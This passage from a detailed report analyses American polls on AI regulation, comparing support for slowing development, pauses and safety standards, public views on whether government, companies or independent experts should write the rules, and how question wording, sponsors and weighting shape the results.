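A majority supported 17 of the 18 proposals. The exception was slowing the overall pace of AI development, which 38% supported. The most popular proposals, on labelling AI-generated content, averaged 91% support. Across all 18, 75% of answers were "support" or "strong support". If everyone rated every proposal, the 17 with majority support averaged about 77%, twice the figure for slowing down.

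This is probably the best evidence that people prefer specific rules to slower development. Participants could have supported every proposal, but most didn't support a slowdown, even though they supported nearly everything else. A general liking for any limit on AI can't explain that pattern.

Still, the 38% does not outweigh the larger polls. Even a random sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points, and working-class adults in three states don't represent the country. The figure counts only those who supported slowing down, so the other 62% would include anyone who took no side.

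The wording may explain part of the gap with Quinnipiac, where 77% wanted to slow down or stop. A slower overall pace would affect all AI, including medical tools and anything else a participant found useful, whereas Quinnipiac's stop option concerned powerful systems and gave safety as the reason. Timing may also matter, because Short and Casper's participants answered a year and a half earlier, before the heads of the leading AI companies had asked for a slowdown.

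The other 17 proposals may also have affected how respondents judged a slowdown. Someone who has just read a list of concrete measures, each aimed at a particular problem, may find a general slowdown too broad. In a poll only about speed, respondents can express concern only by supporting a slowdown. The two results are compatible if many people want slower development mainly to make AI safer, and lose interest in it when they see a more direct way to do that.

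### Wanting standards and a slower pace together

Most Americans want both safety standards and slower AI development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Since 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, at least 63% of adults must have held both views.

Since 30% wanted a halt and 14% didn't support the standards, at least 16% must have wanted both. That is more than half of those who wanted a halt, and for them the two policies didn't compete.

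Most of the 86% who supported safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" wanted a slowdown anyway, so their support doesn't show that they would accept one they didn't want. The 23% who did not choose slowing down or stopping development are a better test. At least 9% of all adults were in that group and still supported the standards, so at least roughly two in five of the people who had not asked for slower development would accept it for the sake of safety.

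Few people want companies to develop AI without rules. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 17% chose no regulation when the alternative was a ban, and 8% did when the alternative was standards. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks. Only 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation, even though the word "innovation" seems to make that option more attractive.

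The people who rejected a ban in June therefore didn't necessarily want fast AI development, because the description of the policy they chose didn't mention pace. Most Americans who are asked about pace want slower development. It would be a mistake for politicians to cite the 66% to 21% result as a mandate to accelerate, or for campaigners to cite the 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation as a mandate for a pause.

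According to Claims Journal, 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents agreed that staying ahead of China was important, but it was unclear how they would weigh this against safety. At least 46% of adults must have held that view while also wanting companies to slow down or stop. AP-NORC's ratings suggest that people would put safety first. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half gave the same rating to competing with China. However, respondents rated each goal separately and were not asked to choose between them.

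### Standards that government and companies write together

None of these results directly tests the claim that the public prefers joint standards to a pause. The AI Policy Institute never asked people to choose between a halt and standards written jointly by government and companies, and Quinnipiac's four options were about the pace of AI development. Short and Casper's participants rated each proposal separately. The polls support one part of the claim, that people prefer standards to a halt, but they don't show whether people want companies to help write those standards.

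The standards that won in the June survey were mandatory, but the White House accord, the most prominent American attempt at joint standards, is voluntary. A supporter of binding standards could easily reject the accord, since most voters in that survey also wanted review to be required.

These choices also leave out the months or years that governments and companies would need to write standards. Respondents compared a halt with standards that appeared ready for use. Voters are unlikely to be patient about the delay. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% thought it very urgent.

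A fair test would ask people to choose between two policies covering the same period. One would halt the building of more powerful systems while government and companies write binding standards. The other would let development continue while they write the same standards as fast as they can. Both include joint drafting, so they would differ only in the pause. A second question could keep the pause constant and change who drafts the standards. Some people who chose standards over a ban in June might well choose the halt in the first question, because they would no longer have to give up the standards to get it.

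## Who do people want to write the standards?

Most Americans want the government to lead in setting AI safety standards. Many would also let companies agree on shared rules, but very few want each company to decide for itself whether its models are safe. Pollsters have seldom offered joint drafting by government and companies as an answer, so most of the evidence on it comes from questions that list the two as separate choices.

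### Government rules and shared company rules

At first sight, a 2025 Gallup survey strongly supports the idea that people want both sides to write the rules. Gallup ran it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 97% of adults wanted some rules for AI safety and security. People could choose more than one answer on who should make the rules and who should test AI systems before release:

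| Task | Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | The US government creates rules for companies | 54% |
| Making rules | Companies work together on a shared set of rules | 53% |
| Making rules | Each company creates its own rules | 16% |
| Testing | Independent experts | 72% |
| Testing | The government | 48% |
| Testing | Each company | 37% |

The 54% and the 53% may be largely different people, so these figures don't show that a majority wants government and companies to write rules together. The share who chose both answers could be anywhere from 7% (54 + 53 − 100), if everyone chose at least one of them, to 53%, if everyone in the smaller group also chose the other answer.

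This range narrows if the 97% of adults who wanted rules are exactly those who chose at least one of the three answers on making rules. In that case, at most 97% chose at least one of the first two answers, so at least 54 + 53 − 97 = 10% chose both. Only 16% chose the third answer, so at least 97 − 16 = 81% chose at least one of the first two, and at most 54 + 53 − 81 = 26% chose both. Gallup did not publish the actual overlap.

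People who chose both answers also did not necessarily want the government and companies to write rules together. Someone could want Congress to pass a law and companies to keep a stricter code, with neither side helping to draft the other's. Someone who does want joint drafting might have chosen only the government answer, since a jointly written law is still a government rule. The survey shows that a majority approves of each source of rules, but not that a majority wants to combine them.

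People were more willing to choose several testers than several rule-makers. The three testing answers add up to 157%, so at least 29% of adults named more than one tester. On the same assumption as before, at most 26% named more than one rule-maker.

In the same survey, 80% of adults thought the government should maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Only 54% chose the government as a rule-maker, so at least 26% wanted it to maintain safety rules but did not choose it to create them. They may have imagined companies writing the rules and officials upholding them, which would be close to co-development. Or they may have answered two general questions without considering whether their answers were consistent.

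### Partnerships to run advanced AI

Some surveys do include a joint arrangement. In the 2022 international survey that found 70% support for co-regulation, respondents could also favour every other arrangement. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, made respondents choose between arrangements. It surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population.

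Respondents first rated how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 78% gave it at least six and 48% gave it ten. They then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary and none of the above.

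More than half of the people who chose one of the listed arrangements picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues conclude that Americans may see cooperative bodies as more legitimate than national control or purely private governance. However, only the public-private partnership clearly pairs government with companies, since a multinational partnership could consist entirely of governments.

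The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat it as a way of giving no opinion, which is plausible because the list had no "don't know" option. Respondents could also have chosen it because they distrusted every body on the list or wanted one that was missing. The question about oversight had mentioned a non-profit organisation as a possible overseer, but this list did not include one.

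The phrase "manage and operate" also limits what the study can show about standards, because operating an AI system means running it day to day and controlling who may use it. Someone might trust a partnership to run a powerful model and still want Congress to write the rules for it. Sargent and colleagues used this wording because they thought people would find it easier than a more abstract question about governance.

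The study's statistical model gives another reason for caution. It estimates the odds that a person chose each arrangement rather than "none of the above", holding constant age, sex, income and views on American and Chinese leadership in AI. For a multinational partnership, the coefficient on the importance of oversight is 0.208, which means that each extra point in that rating multiplies the odds by *e*^0.208, or about 1.23. Someone who rated oversight at ten rather than five therefore had about 2.8 times the odds of choosing a partnership. For the same difference in rating, the odds of choosing the US government were about 1.7 times as high, and the odds of choosing private firms were more than a third lower.

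People who cared more about oversight were more likely to want governments to run AI, but not clearly more likely to want a public-private partnership to do so. Sex and income mattered much more to the choice of a partnership. Men's odds of choosing one were about 2.6 times women's, and the odds for households with incomes of at least $100,000 were about 2.9 times those for households below $25,000. Men were also more likely to choose private firms and multinational bodies, so part of the difference between men and women may reflect men's greater confidence in giving any answer.

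### Should government or companies lead?

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and required review to voluntary review by a similar margin.

Neither question had a joint option, so supporters of co-development had to pick a side. Many could have picked "government-led", because a government can lead the drafting and still have company engineers write parts of the text. The 62% therefore shows whom people want in charge without showing whether they want others involved. The question on review is more about legal force than authorship, since companies could write a standard that the law then makes compulsory.

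In one survey item, the AI Policy Institute (2026) told voters about an existing arrangement between the federal government and the largest AI developers, under which federal experts test the developers' strongest models. This was probably the item on national-security testing, which 59% supported and 23% opposed, the smallest majority among eight questions on federal oversight. Mentioning the companies may have put some voters off, but the emphasis on national security could have too.

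In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 61% of registered voters chose some part of government to oversee AI, almost exactly the AI Policy Institute's 62%. The technology industry was the most common single answer, at 28%, only because the poll split the government vote among state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). Balara describes voters as divided, and they were divided about which part of government should oversee AI.

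Voters also disagree about which level of government should lead, or haven't considered it. In a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were unsure (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Companies do better when voters don't have to choose between them and the government. In May, Fox News (2026) found that 54% of registered voters wanted the tech industry to have a great deal of responsibility, compared with 51% for the federal government and 39% for state governments. The industry's three-point lead over the federal government is too small to mean much in a sample of 1,002. These figures imply that between 5% and 51% of voters in the sample wanted both the industry and the federal government to have a great deal of responsibility.

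This is some of the better evidence that people want companies involved, but "responsibility" is ambiguous. A voter might want companies to help write the rules, or might only think that those who build a dangerous product should make it safe and answer for the damage if they don't. A voter with the second view might still want companies to have no part in writing the rules.

Governments and companies could also divide the work. Politico's *Poll* describes a 2026 survey in which one answer was for the government to set broad principles and let companies work out the details. About three in four Trump voters chose either that or strict regulation, while 13% wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide. Because Politico combined the two answers, the result is good evidence that Trump voters want the government to act, but not that they want companies to work out the details.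 The two approaches could differ greatly in practice, because a principle such as "models must be safe before release" would leave companies to decide what counts as safe, which is most of the work of writing a standard.

### How much does the author matter?

People may care less about who writes a rule than about what it is meant to achieve. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. This randomization lets researchers estimate how much each feature adds to a package's appeal.

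In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people through online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal had three features:

- Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
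- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would regulate AI at either the national or the international level.

A proposal's purpose mattered most. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Government authorship and international scope each made a difference of roughly 3 points.

These gaps are smaller than they would be in a direct contest, because the two proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs and the same author about as often. A shared feature couldn't affect the choice. Dividing each gap by the remaining 57% gives a margin of about 21 points when the purposes differed and 5 points when the authors did. People therefore chose safety over innovation by roughly 61% to 39%, but government over technology firms by only about 53% to 47%.

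Lundgren and Tallberg also found that the effects of a proposal's features are roughly additive. A safety proposal from technology firms would therefore win about 9 points more often than an innovation proposal from the government. Many people seem to see a company's authorship as a drawback that a good purpose can outweigh.

Government's lead over firms was much smaller in the experiment than in the AI Policy Institute's survey, where 72% of those with an opinion preferred government-led standards. One reason is that the institute asked only who should lead, whereas people in the experiment could focus on a proposal's purpose. In the experiment, respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred standards written by government, those in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred standards written by technology firms.

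Preferences also varied by topic. People preferred governments to write the standards for policing and warfare but had no clear preference for the workplace, where companies are the main users of AI. Safety standards for frontier AI are a different topic, and people could want different authors for different standards. They may see standards against AI-assisted bioweapons as closer to warfare and standards for testing a commercial chatbot as closer to the workplace.

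The preference for government also grew during the survey. Compared with the first topic people saw, it was about 4 points stronger on the second and about 3 points stronger on the third. Since the average across all three was only about 3 points, people had almost no preference for government on the first topic. They may not have had firm views on who should write AI rules before they began to compare proposals.

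A small average doesn't prove that people are indifferent, because the average would also be close to zero if slightly more than half of respondents strongly wanted the government to write the standards and the rest strongly wanted firms to. The experiment didn't offer joint authorship as an option, so it can't show how many people on each side would have preferred government and firms to work together. It does show that a joint process would probably lose support if people thought its purpose was to help the industry grow.

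### Distrust of companies

Many Americans suspect that companies would use a role in rule-making to help themselves. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43% of adults thought regulations drafted by the industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies. Only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, and the other 48% gave neither answer. These figures concern proposals from the industry, however, and people might be less suspicious of rules that officials had helped to write.

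Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, polled 2,257 likely voters in November 2025. Its *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports that 70% distrusted technology companies to give safety enough priority when developing AI, while 12% trusted them. In the same poll, 78% thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, and 6% thought they had too little. The 78% may be somewhat high, because voters who thought the companies' influence was about right could only answer "not sure". Even so, few voters wanted companies to have more influence, which co-development could easily give them.

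Later polls have found similar distrust. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup found in 2026 that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

Many people, though, think AI companies have motives besides self-interest. In a May 2026 poll of 2,064 adults, CBS News (2026) found that 78% thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, and 71% thought they were doing so to make scientific and medical advances. At least 49% therefore saw both motives. Someone who sees both could reasonably want to hear what companies know without letting them control the rules.

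### Distrust of government

Most Americans also doubt the government's ability to oversee AI. In the CBS News poll, 67% thought US government policy would probably or certainly not make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways, and 32% thought it would. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that majorities across age groups and education levels shared this doubt.

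Some of the distrust is aimed at the current administration. Tech Oversight, a group critical of large technology companies, commissioned a poll of 1,800 registered voters in December 2025. Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026) gives these answers on how much they trusted the Trump administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public:

| Trust in the Trump administration | Share of voters |
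|---|---|
| A great deal | 15% |
| A fair amount | 21% |
| Not a lot | 16% |
| Not at all | 39% |
| Not sure | 9% |

In total, 36% had at least a fair amount of trust in the government and 55% had little or none. Trust in the companies was even lower, with only 12% in the Demand Progress poll trusting them to prioritise safety. The two polls asked different questions, so the threefold difference is only a rough guide, but it helps explain why people who distrust both sides would still put the government in charge.

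People can have a low opinion of government AI policy because they want more of it. In June and July 2026, 68% of adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% said it had done too much. The share saying "too little" was 65% in the spring, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. People who think the government has done too little have good reason to doubt that its policies will ensure appropriate use, but they might want stronger government rules rather than a bigger role for companies.

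The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% thought the government had done too little. The share was 83% among those who expected a very negative effect. Both figures come from the spring survey.

Voters also treat AI differently from other industries. In the Demand Progress poll, they were evenly split on business in general, with 45% worried more that the government would regulate it too much and 44% that it would not regulate it enough. On AI, 68% worried more about too little regulation and 21% about too much. Many people who are wary of government intervention elsewhere must therefore want it for AI.

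People who distrust both governments and AI companies might still want them to write the standards together, expecting officials to watch for self-serving rules and companies to point out unworkable ones. Or they might oppose it because they expect regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Polls on trust don't show which outcome people expect.

### The case for independent experts

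Independent experts could be an alternative to the government and the companies. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems, far more than wanted the government or the companies to. Support is even higher when people consider independent review alone. In Verasight's July 2026 poll, 89% of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment.

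There is some evidence that people would trust experts to write standards as well as to test systems against them. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) found that trust in government and industry to regulate AI had stopped growing, while Americans in both parties trusted independent experts to create guardrails. Fathom is a non-profit that promotes new forms of AI governance and argues for bringing different groups together to build oversight.

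The word "independent" is attractive, but a real expert body would have to show that it was independent. A few companies hold much of the technical knowledge about frontier AI, which Sargent and colleagues give as a reason for the interest in public-private models. Experts may have worked for those companies, or may need their permission to study the newest systems. A respondent who pictures a neutral scientist might be less enthusiastic about a panel of former AI company employees.

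People also support having a public agency write the standards, especially one that no single party controls. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. About half as many trusted the Trump administration to regulate it well, which suggests that many people distinguish the institution from the politicians in office. Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* describes similar support in political battlegrounds for a new federal agency and a government-designed safety test for AI models.

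These results complicate the claim that people want regulators and companies to develop standards together, because many people trust experts more than either. Having experts draft the standards and an agency adopt them might be more popular than co-development. Companies would probably still have to supply much of the evidence.

### Contributing to the rules or deciding them

Writing the rules "together" can mean anything from a company answering an official's questions to a company having a veto over the final text. Support varies widely across that range. At one end, CISSM, a security policy research centre at the University of Maryland, found that 74% favoured requiring companies to give the government information for tests and audits of their AI. It found that 78% would let the government audit AI programs already in use and make companies fix any problems, almost the same as the 77%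 in 2024.

In the Demand Progress poll, 86% of voters said developers should have to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models, while 7% said developers should determine for themselves whether a model is safe enough. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, cites a finding that, by six to one, Americans reject self-regulation of AI risks by the tech industry.

| What companies would do | Source | Support |
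|---|---|---|
| Give the government information for tests and audits | CISSM | 74% would require it |
| Agree on shared rules with other companies | Vigers and Lall | 53% |
| Test their own systems before release | Vigers and Lall | 37% |
| Lead the writing of standards | AI Policy Institute | 24%, against 62% for government |
| Write their own separate rules | Vigers and Lall | 16% |
| Decide for themselves whether a model is safe to release | Demand Progress | 7%, against 86% for national standards |

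Support is generally lower where companies would have more control. Some of the decline comes from the question format, because the 24% and the 7% are from forced choices, while people could approve of shared company rules without rejecting another option. But the format can't explain the drop from 53% for shared rules to 16% for separate ones, since both figures come from the same Gallup question. People seem more willing to let companies write the rules when no company can write one to suit itself.

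If the two samples held similar views, at least 29% of people would accept shared company rules (53%) but wouldn't choose company-led standards over government-led ones (24%). These people are probably the most likely to support co-development, provided that the government has the final say.

Within that range, co-development could mean that officials write the standards after hearing from companies, that the two sides draft them with equal votes, or that companies write a draft for officials to approve. The first form fits the polls best because it uses what companies know while leaving the government in charge. Equal votes would be riskier, since a company could block a rule that most voters wanted. If companies wrote the first draft, much would depend on whether officials had the expertise and time to change it.

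The White House accord gives companies more control than most of these answers support, because companies set the standards and no official can enforce them. But its independent outside auditor fits the strong support for expert testing.

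## How far do the answers depend on wording, sponsor and information?

The wording of a question can raise or lower support for an AI policy by 10 points or more, and a poll's sponsor usually has a say in the wording. Wording mostly affects the size of a majority and seldom changes which side is ahead, though it may have done so at least once.

### Agreement bias

Some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster gives them, because agreeing is polite or takes less thought. Researchers can estimate this agreement bias by showing the same people a statement and its opposite, as the 2023 AIMS survey did. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 1,099 US adults answered two statements, one supporting "government regulation that slows down AI development" and the other opposing it. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly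 agree), the supporting statement averaged 4.90 and the opposing one 3.40.

Without agreement bias, the two averages should add up to 8, because someone who answers 5 to one statement should answer 3 to its opposite, but they add up to 8.30. If the bias raised both averages equally, it added 0.15 to each, and correcting for it lowers support from 4.90 to 4.75, still above the neutral midpoint of 4. Agreement bias would then account for about a sixth of the apparent lean towards slower development (0.15 of 0.90), and the rest appears to be real.

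The survey had no opposing versions of its statements on bans, so the same correction isn't possible for them. Support for banning AI smarter than humans averaged 4.66. Correcting for a bias of the same size would lower that to about 4.5, still on the side of a ban.

The highest figures in the June 2026 survey of likely voters also come from agree-or-disagree statements. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of every question. Between 82% and 86% agreed with three statements about keeping AI under control, none of which came with an opposing argument. When the institute described a proposal and added a sentence or two from supporters and critics, support ranged from 55% to 71%. The proposals differed, so the format explains only part of the gap.

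One of the three statements also combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Someone who thought the risk was small but wanted Congress to look into it could not answer accurately. The 84% who agreed therefore may not all expect a loss of control.

Agreement bias can't explain why voters preferred standards to a ban, because they had to choose from a list of options rather than agree or disagree with a statement. Forced choices have other weaknesses, including that the result can depend on which options are listed.

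### Which answers people can choose

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared five American surveys for Our World in Data, a research publication. He used only surveys with random samples. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the balance varied a great deal. Three of them show why:

| Survey in 2026 | Negative | In the middle | Positive |
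|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup: more harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac: more harm or more good | 55% | none listed | 34% |

Negative views outnumbered positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey but by only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. The negative shares are close, so most of the difference comes from the positive shares. Many people who choose a middle answer may lean towards optimism when they have to pick a side. The questions also differ, and a person can expect AI to do good without feeling excited about it. Either way, the finding that "only 9% are positive" depends heavily on the middle option.

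Strong opinions are more one-sided. In the Ipsos survey that Roser included, 17% of respondents called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

Two polls from 2023 differed on whether more people expected good or harm from AI. Monmouth University found that 9% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm and 46% expected equal amounts. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found 48% expecting more good, 31% more harm and 19% neither. It had offered more degrees of good and harm to choose from, which probably led fewer people to pick the middle option. Monmouth had also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and Rethink Priorities suggests that this phrase may have made people think of hostile machines. Rethink Priorities surveyed volunteers on a paid-survey website, who may like technology more than other people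 do. Roser's rule of using only random samples would have excluded the Rethink Priorities poll from his comparison.

The options offered affect answers to policy questions just as much. Support for a halt ranged from about a fifth to nearly two thirds depending on the alternative, and opposition to local data centres varied similarly with whether the question included guardrails.

### Reasons and conditions inside the question

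A pollster can also build a reason for saying yes into the description of a policy. TechNet, a technology trade group, asked voters whether they agreed that a single national standard is important so that companies have clear rules and the United States stays competitive. The AI Policy Institute described cybersecurity requirements for AI companies as a way to keep foreign governments from obtaining American technology. About 70% of respondents backed each policy. Both groups worded their questions as if the policy would achieve its purpose, although the institute also included a critic's view about costs and delay.

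The institute's choice between standards and a ban has the same problem, because the description assumed that the standards would work. Its report says the central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached". That is true of its questions on drug-style review and on who should lead, but the three main choices between standards, a ban and no regulation included no argument against standards, such as that they might be expensive or slow, or that companies might find ways around them.

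Question order may also have affected the answers. In the published list, these choices follow 15 other questions about AI, many of which mention cyberattacks, bioweapons or loss of control. If people answered in that order, they had already been thinking about dangers, which probably made them less likely to choose no regulation. The effect on the choice between standards and a ban is harder to guess, because a frightened voter could reasonably choose either.

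A more balanced question might well narrow the 66% to 21% lead of standards over the ban, though nobody has measured the margin fairly. Standards would probably still win, because nearly a quarter of all voters would have to switch from standards to the ban to reverse the result. In 2023, support for a pause was only 7 to 10 points lower in Rethink Priorities' more neutral question than in the three YouGov versions it was compared with.

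### What different sponsors ask

The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) states that the institute educates policymakers and the public about "the urgent need for public oversight of AI". The institute also has a sister organisation that campaigns for AI policies. Many of the institute's questions concern extreme risks. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) surveyed 1,978 registered voters in November 2025. Its questions concern which level of government should make the rules, and companies that operate nationwide have an obvious interest in following one set of rules instead of 50.

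| Sponsor | Wording | Result | Is it balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems" | 86% agree, 6% disagree | No. It mentions no cost and no opposing view. |
| AI Policy Institute | "Keeping powerful AI technology out of the hands of America's enemies" or "Giving AI developers the freedom to innovate" | 71% to 17% | No. The word "enemies" does much of the work, and the goals are compatible. |
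| AI Policy Institute | Government-led or company-led safety standards | 62% to 24% | Mostly. Each side gets an argument, but each option combines two policies. |
| TechNet | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | 71% to 29% | No. The state option sounds chaotic, and there is no compromise or "not sure". |
| AI Policy Institute | States may regulate AI, may not, or may do so until Congress passes a law | 20%, 16% and 50% | Yes. It includes a compromise and a "not sure" answer. |

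The question about who should lead matters most for joint standards. Under the company-led option, companies would both write the standards and judge whether they were meeting them, while under the government-led option the government would do both. Neither option matched the view of voters who wanted companies to write the standards and officials to enforce them. Some of the 62% may have objected more to companies assessing themselves than to companies writing the standards, so the result probably overstates opposition to companies helping to write them.

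TechNet asked voters its main question twice. Before the first time, they had answered questions about China winning the AI race and the benefits of a single standard. Before the second, they answered about a dozen more, nearly all of which presented state laws as a burden or national rules as a benefit. The share preferring a national policy rose from 71% to 75%. That is a small change after so much one-sided material, perhaps because the questions about China and a single standard had already swayed voters, or because most voters like the idea of one national policy anyway.

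TechNet also seems to have run a small wording experiment in the poll. About half the sample saw a statement that individual states should not control AI development for the rest of the country, and 17% of them disagreed. The other half saw "large states like California or Texas" in place of "individual states", and 23% of them disagreed. Naming two states added six points of opposition, slightly more than chance would normally produce.

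TechNet's summary is less reliable than its data. In the summary, TechNet reports that 68% of voters think state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI, but the question was about "national security standards", which few people would expect a city or a state to set. Anyone who read only the summary would think voters had rejected a much wider range of state rules.

The two sponsors' results are compatible. Half of the voters in the institute's poll would let states regulate until Congress acts, and another 20% would let states set their own rules without that condition. People in the first group could easily have chosen "a single national development policy" in TechNet's poll, because that is what they are waiting for. Most voters seem to want national rules, and most would let states act in the meantime. TechNet never asked how strict the national policy should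 be, so its 71% result doesn't show whether voters prefer light or demanding rules.

Readers can find these problems only because both sponsors published their full wording. A sponsor's interest is a good reason to look for them, but a loaded question can still provide useful evidence, such as TechNet's small shift from 71% to 75%.

### What the margin of error covers

A poll's published margin of error can show how much precision it lost through weighting. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is widest when a result is 50%, where it equals 0.98/√*n*. That gives about 3.1 points for 1,007 people, but the AI Policy Institute reports 4.2. Solving the formula for *n* with the reported margin gives (0.98/0.042)², or roughly 545. The survey is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 545 people, which is its effective sample size.

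The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) helps explain the loss. The survey reached 55 Hispanic voters and 185 Black voters, but each group makes up 11% of the weighted results, so on average each Hispanic respondent counts about twice and each Black respondent about 0.6 times. The result then depends more on the few people whose answers count for more.

Statisticians estimate the effective sample size by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By that formula, weighting by race alone would reduce the sample of 1,007 to an effective size of about 930. The institute also weighted by gender, education, age, past vote and performance on attention checks, which presumably accounts for most of the remaining reduction.

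Other AI polls lose precision in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports an even wider margin of error for a February 2026 poll of likely voters. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), based on a randomly recruited panel, reports a design effect of 1.68, which is the factor by which weighting and sampling methods shrink the effective sample.

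| Poll | Respondents | Margin by the simple formula | Published margin | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 | 2.7 | 3.5 | about 790 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 | about 545 |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 | 3.1 | 4.7 | about 435 |

A wide margin of error may only mean that a pollster has been candid about the effect of weighting. TechNet reports a margin of 2 points, slightly less than the 2.2 that the simple formula gives for its sample, so it seems to have made little or no allowance for weighting.

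These margins don't cover the effects of question wording and order, careless answers, or differences between those who take part and those who don't. Such errors would remain even if the pollster questioned millions of people in the same way. Fox News prints a reminder with its polls that "question wording and order can influence results".

Opt-in panels are especially prone to careless answers. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked its random panel the same question, and 3% agreed.

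Errors of this kind distort rare opinions more than common ones. Suppose one respondent in ten picks at random among three answers. A view that 3% hold would appear to have 6% support, while a view that 70% hold would appear to have 66%. Random clicking would therefore make the lead of standards over a ban look smaller than it is. It would distort small results more, inflating figures such as the 8% who chose no regulation over standards.

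A self-selected panel could still lean one way on AI. The best reassurance is that random samples point in the same direction on related questions. For example, about two thirds of adults in Annenberg's random panel thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But nobody has asked a random sample to choose between standards and a ban.

### Opinions people form on the spot

Many people have never considered whether AI companies should pause or what a safety standard would contain. When a pollster asks, they may base their answer on whatever the question has just told them. Rethink Priorities warned about such "pseudo-opinions" in 2023.

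Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Pew often offers "not sure" as an answer because most people don't think about AI much. On some questions, around a fifth of people choose it. TechNet's main question had no such option, so undecided voters had to favour one side.

Even nearly identical questions can produce very different results. In January 2023, Monmouth found 55% in favour of a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the FDA regulates medicines, and 41% against. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and found 70% in favour and 21% against. The samples differed, and AI was in the news more by then, but the 15-point gap in support also suggests that many people had no settled view.

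Questions about human extinction are even harder to interpret. In 2023, 44% told YouGov that AI was very or somewhat likely to cause extinction, in a question that set no time limit. Rethink Priorities estimated that 22% thought this was at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. When asked to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a list, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. These figures can all be right because the questions were different.

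Rethink Priorities also warned that people can take "how concerned are you?" to mean how likely an outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. The warning applies to the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists, but some respondents may think it extremely unlikely and be concerned only because the outcome would be so terrible.

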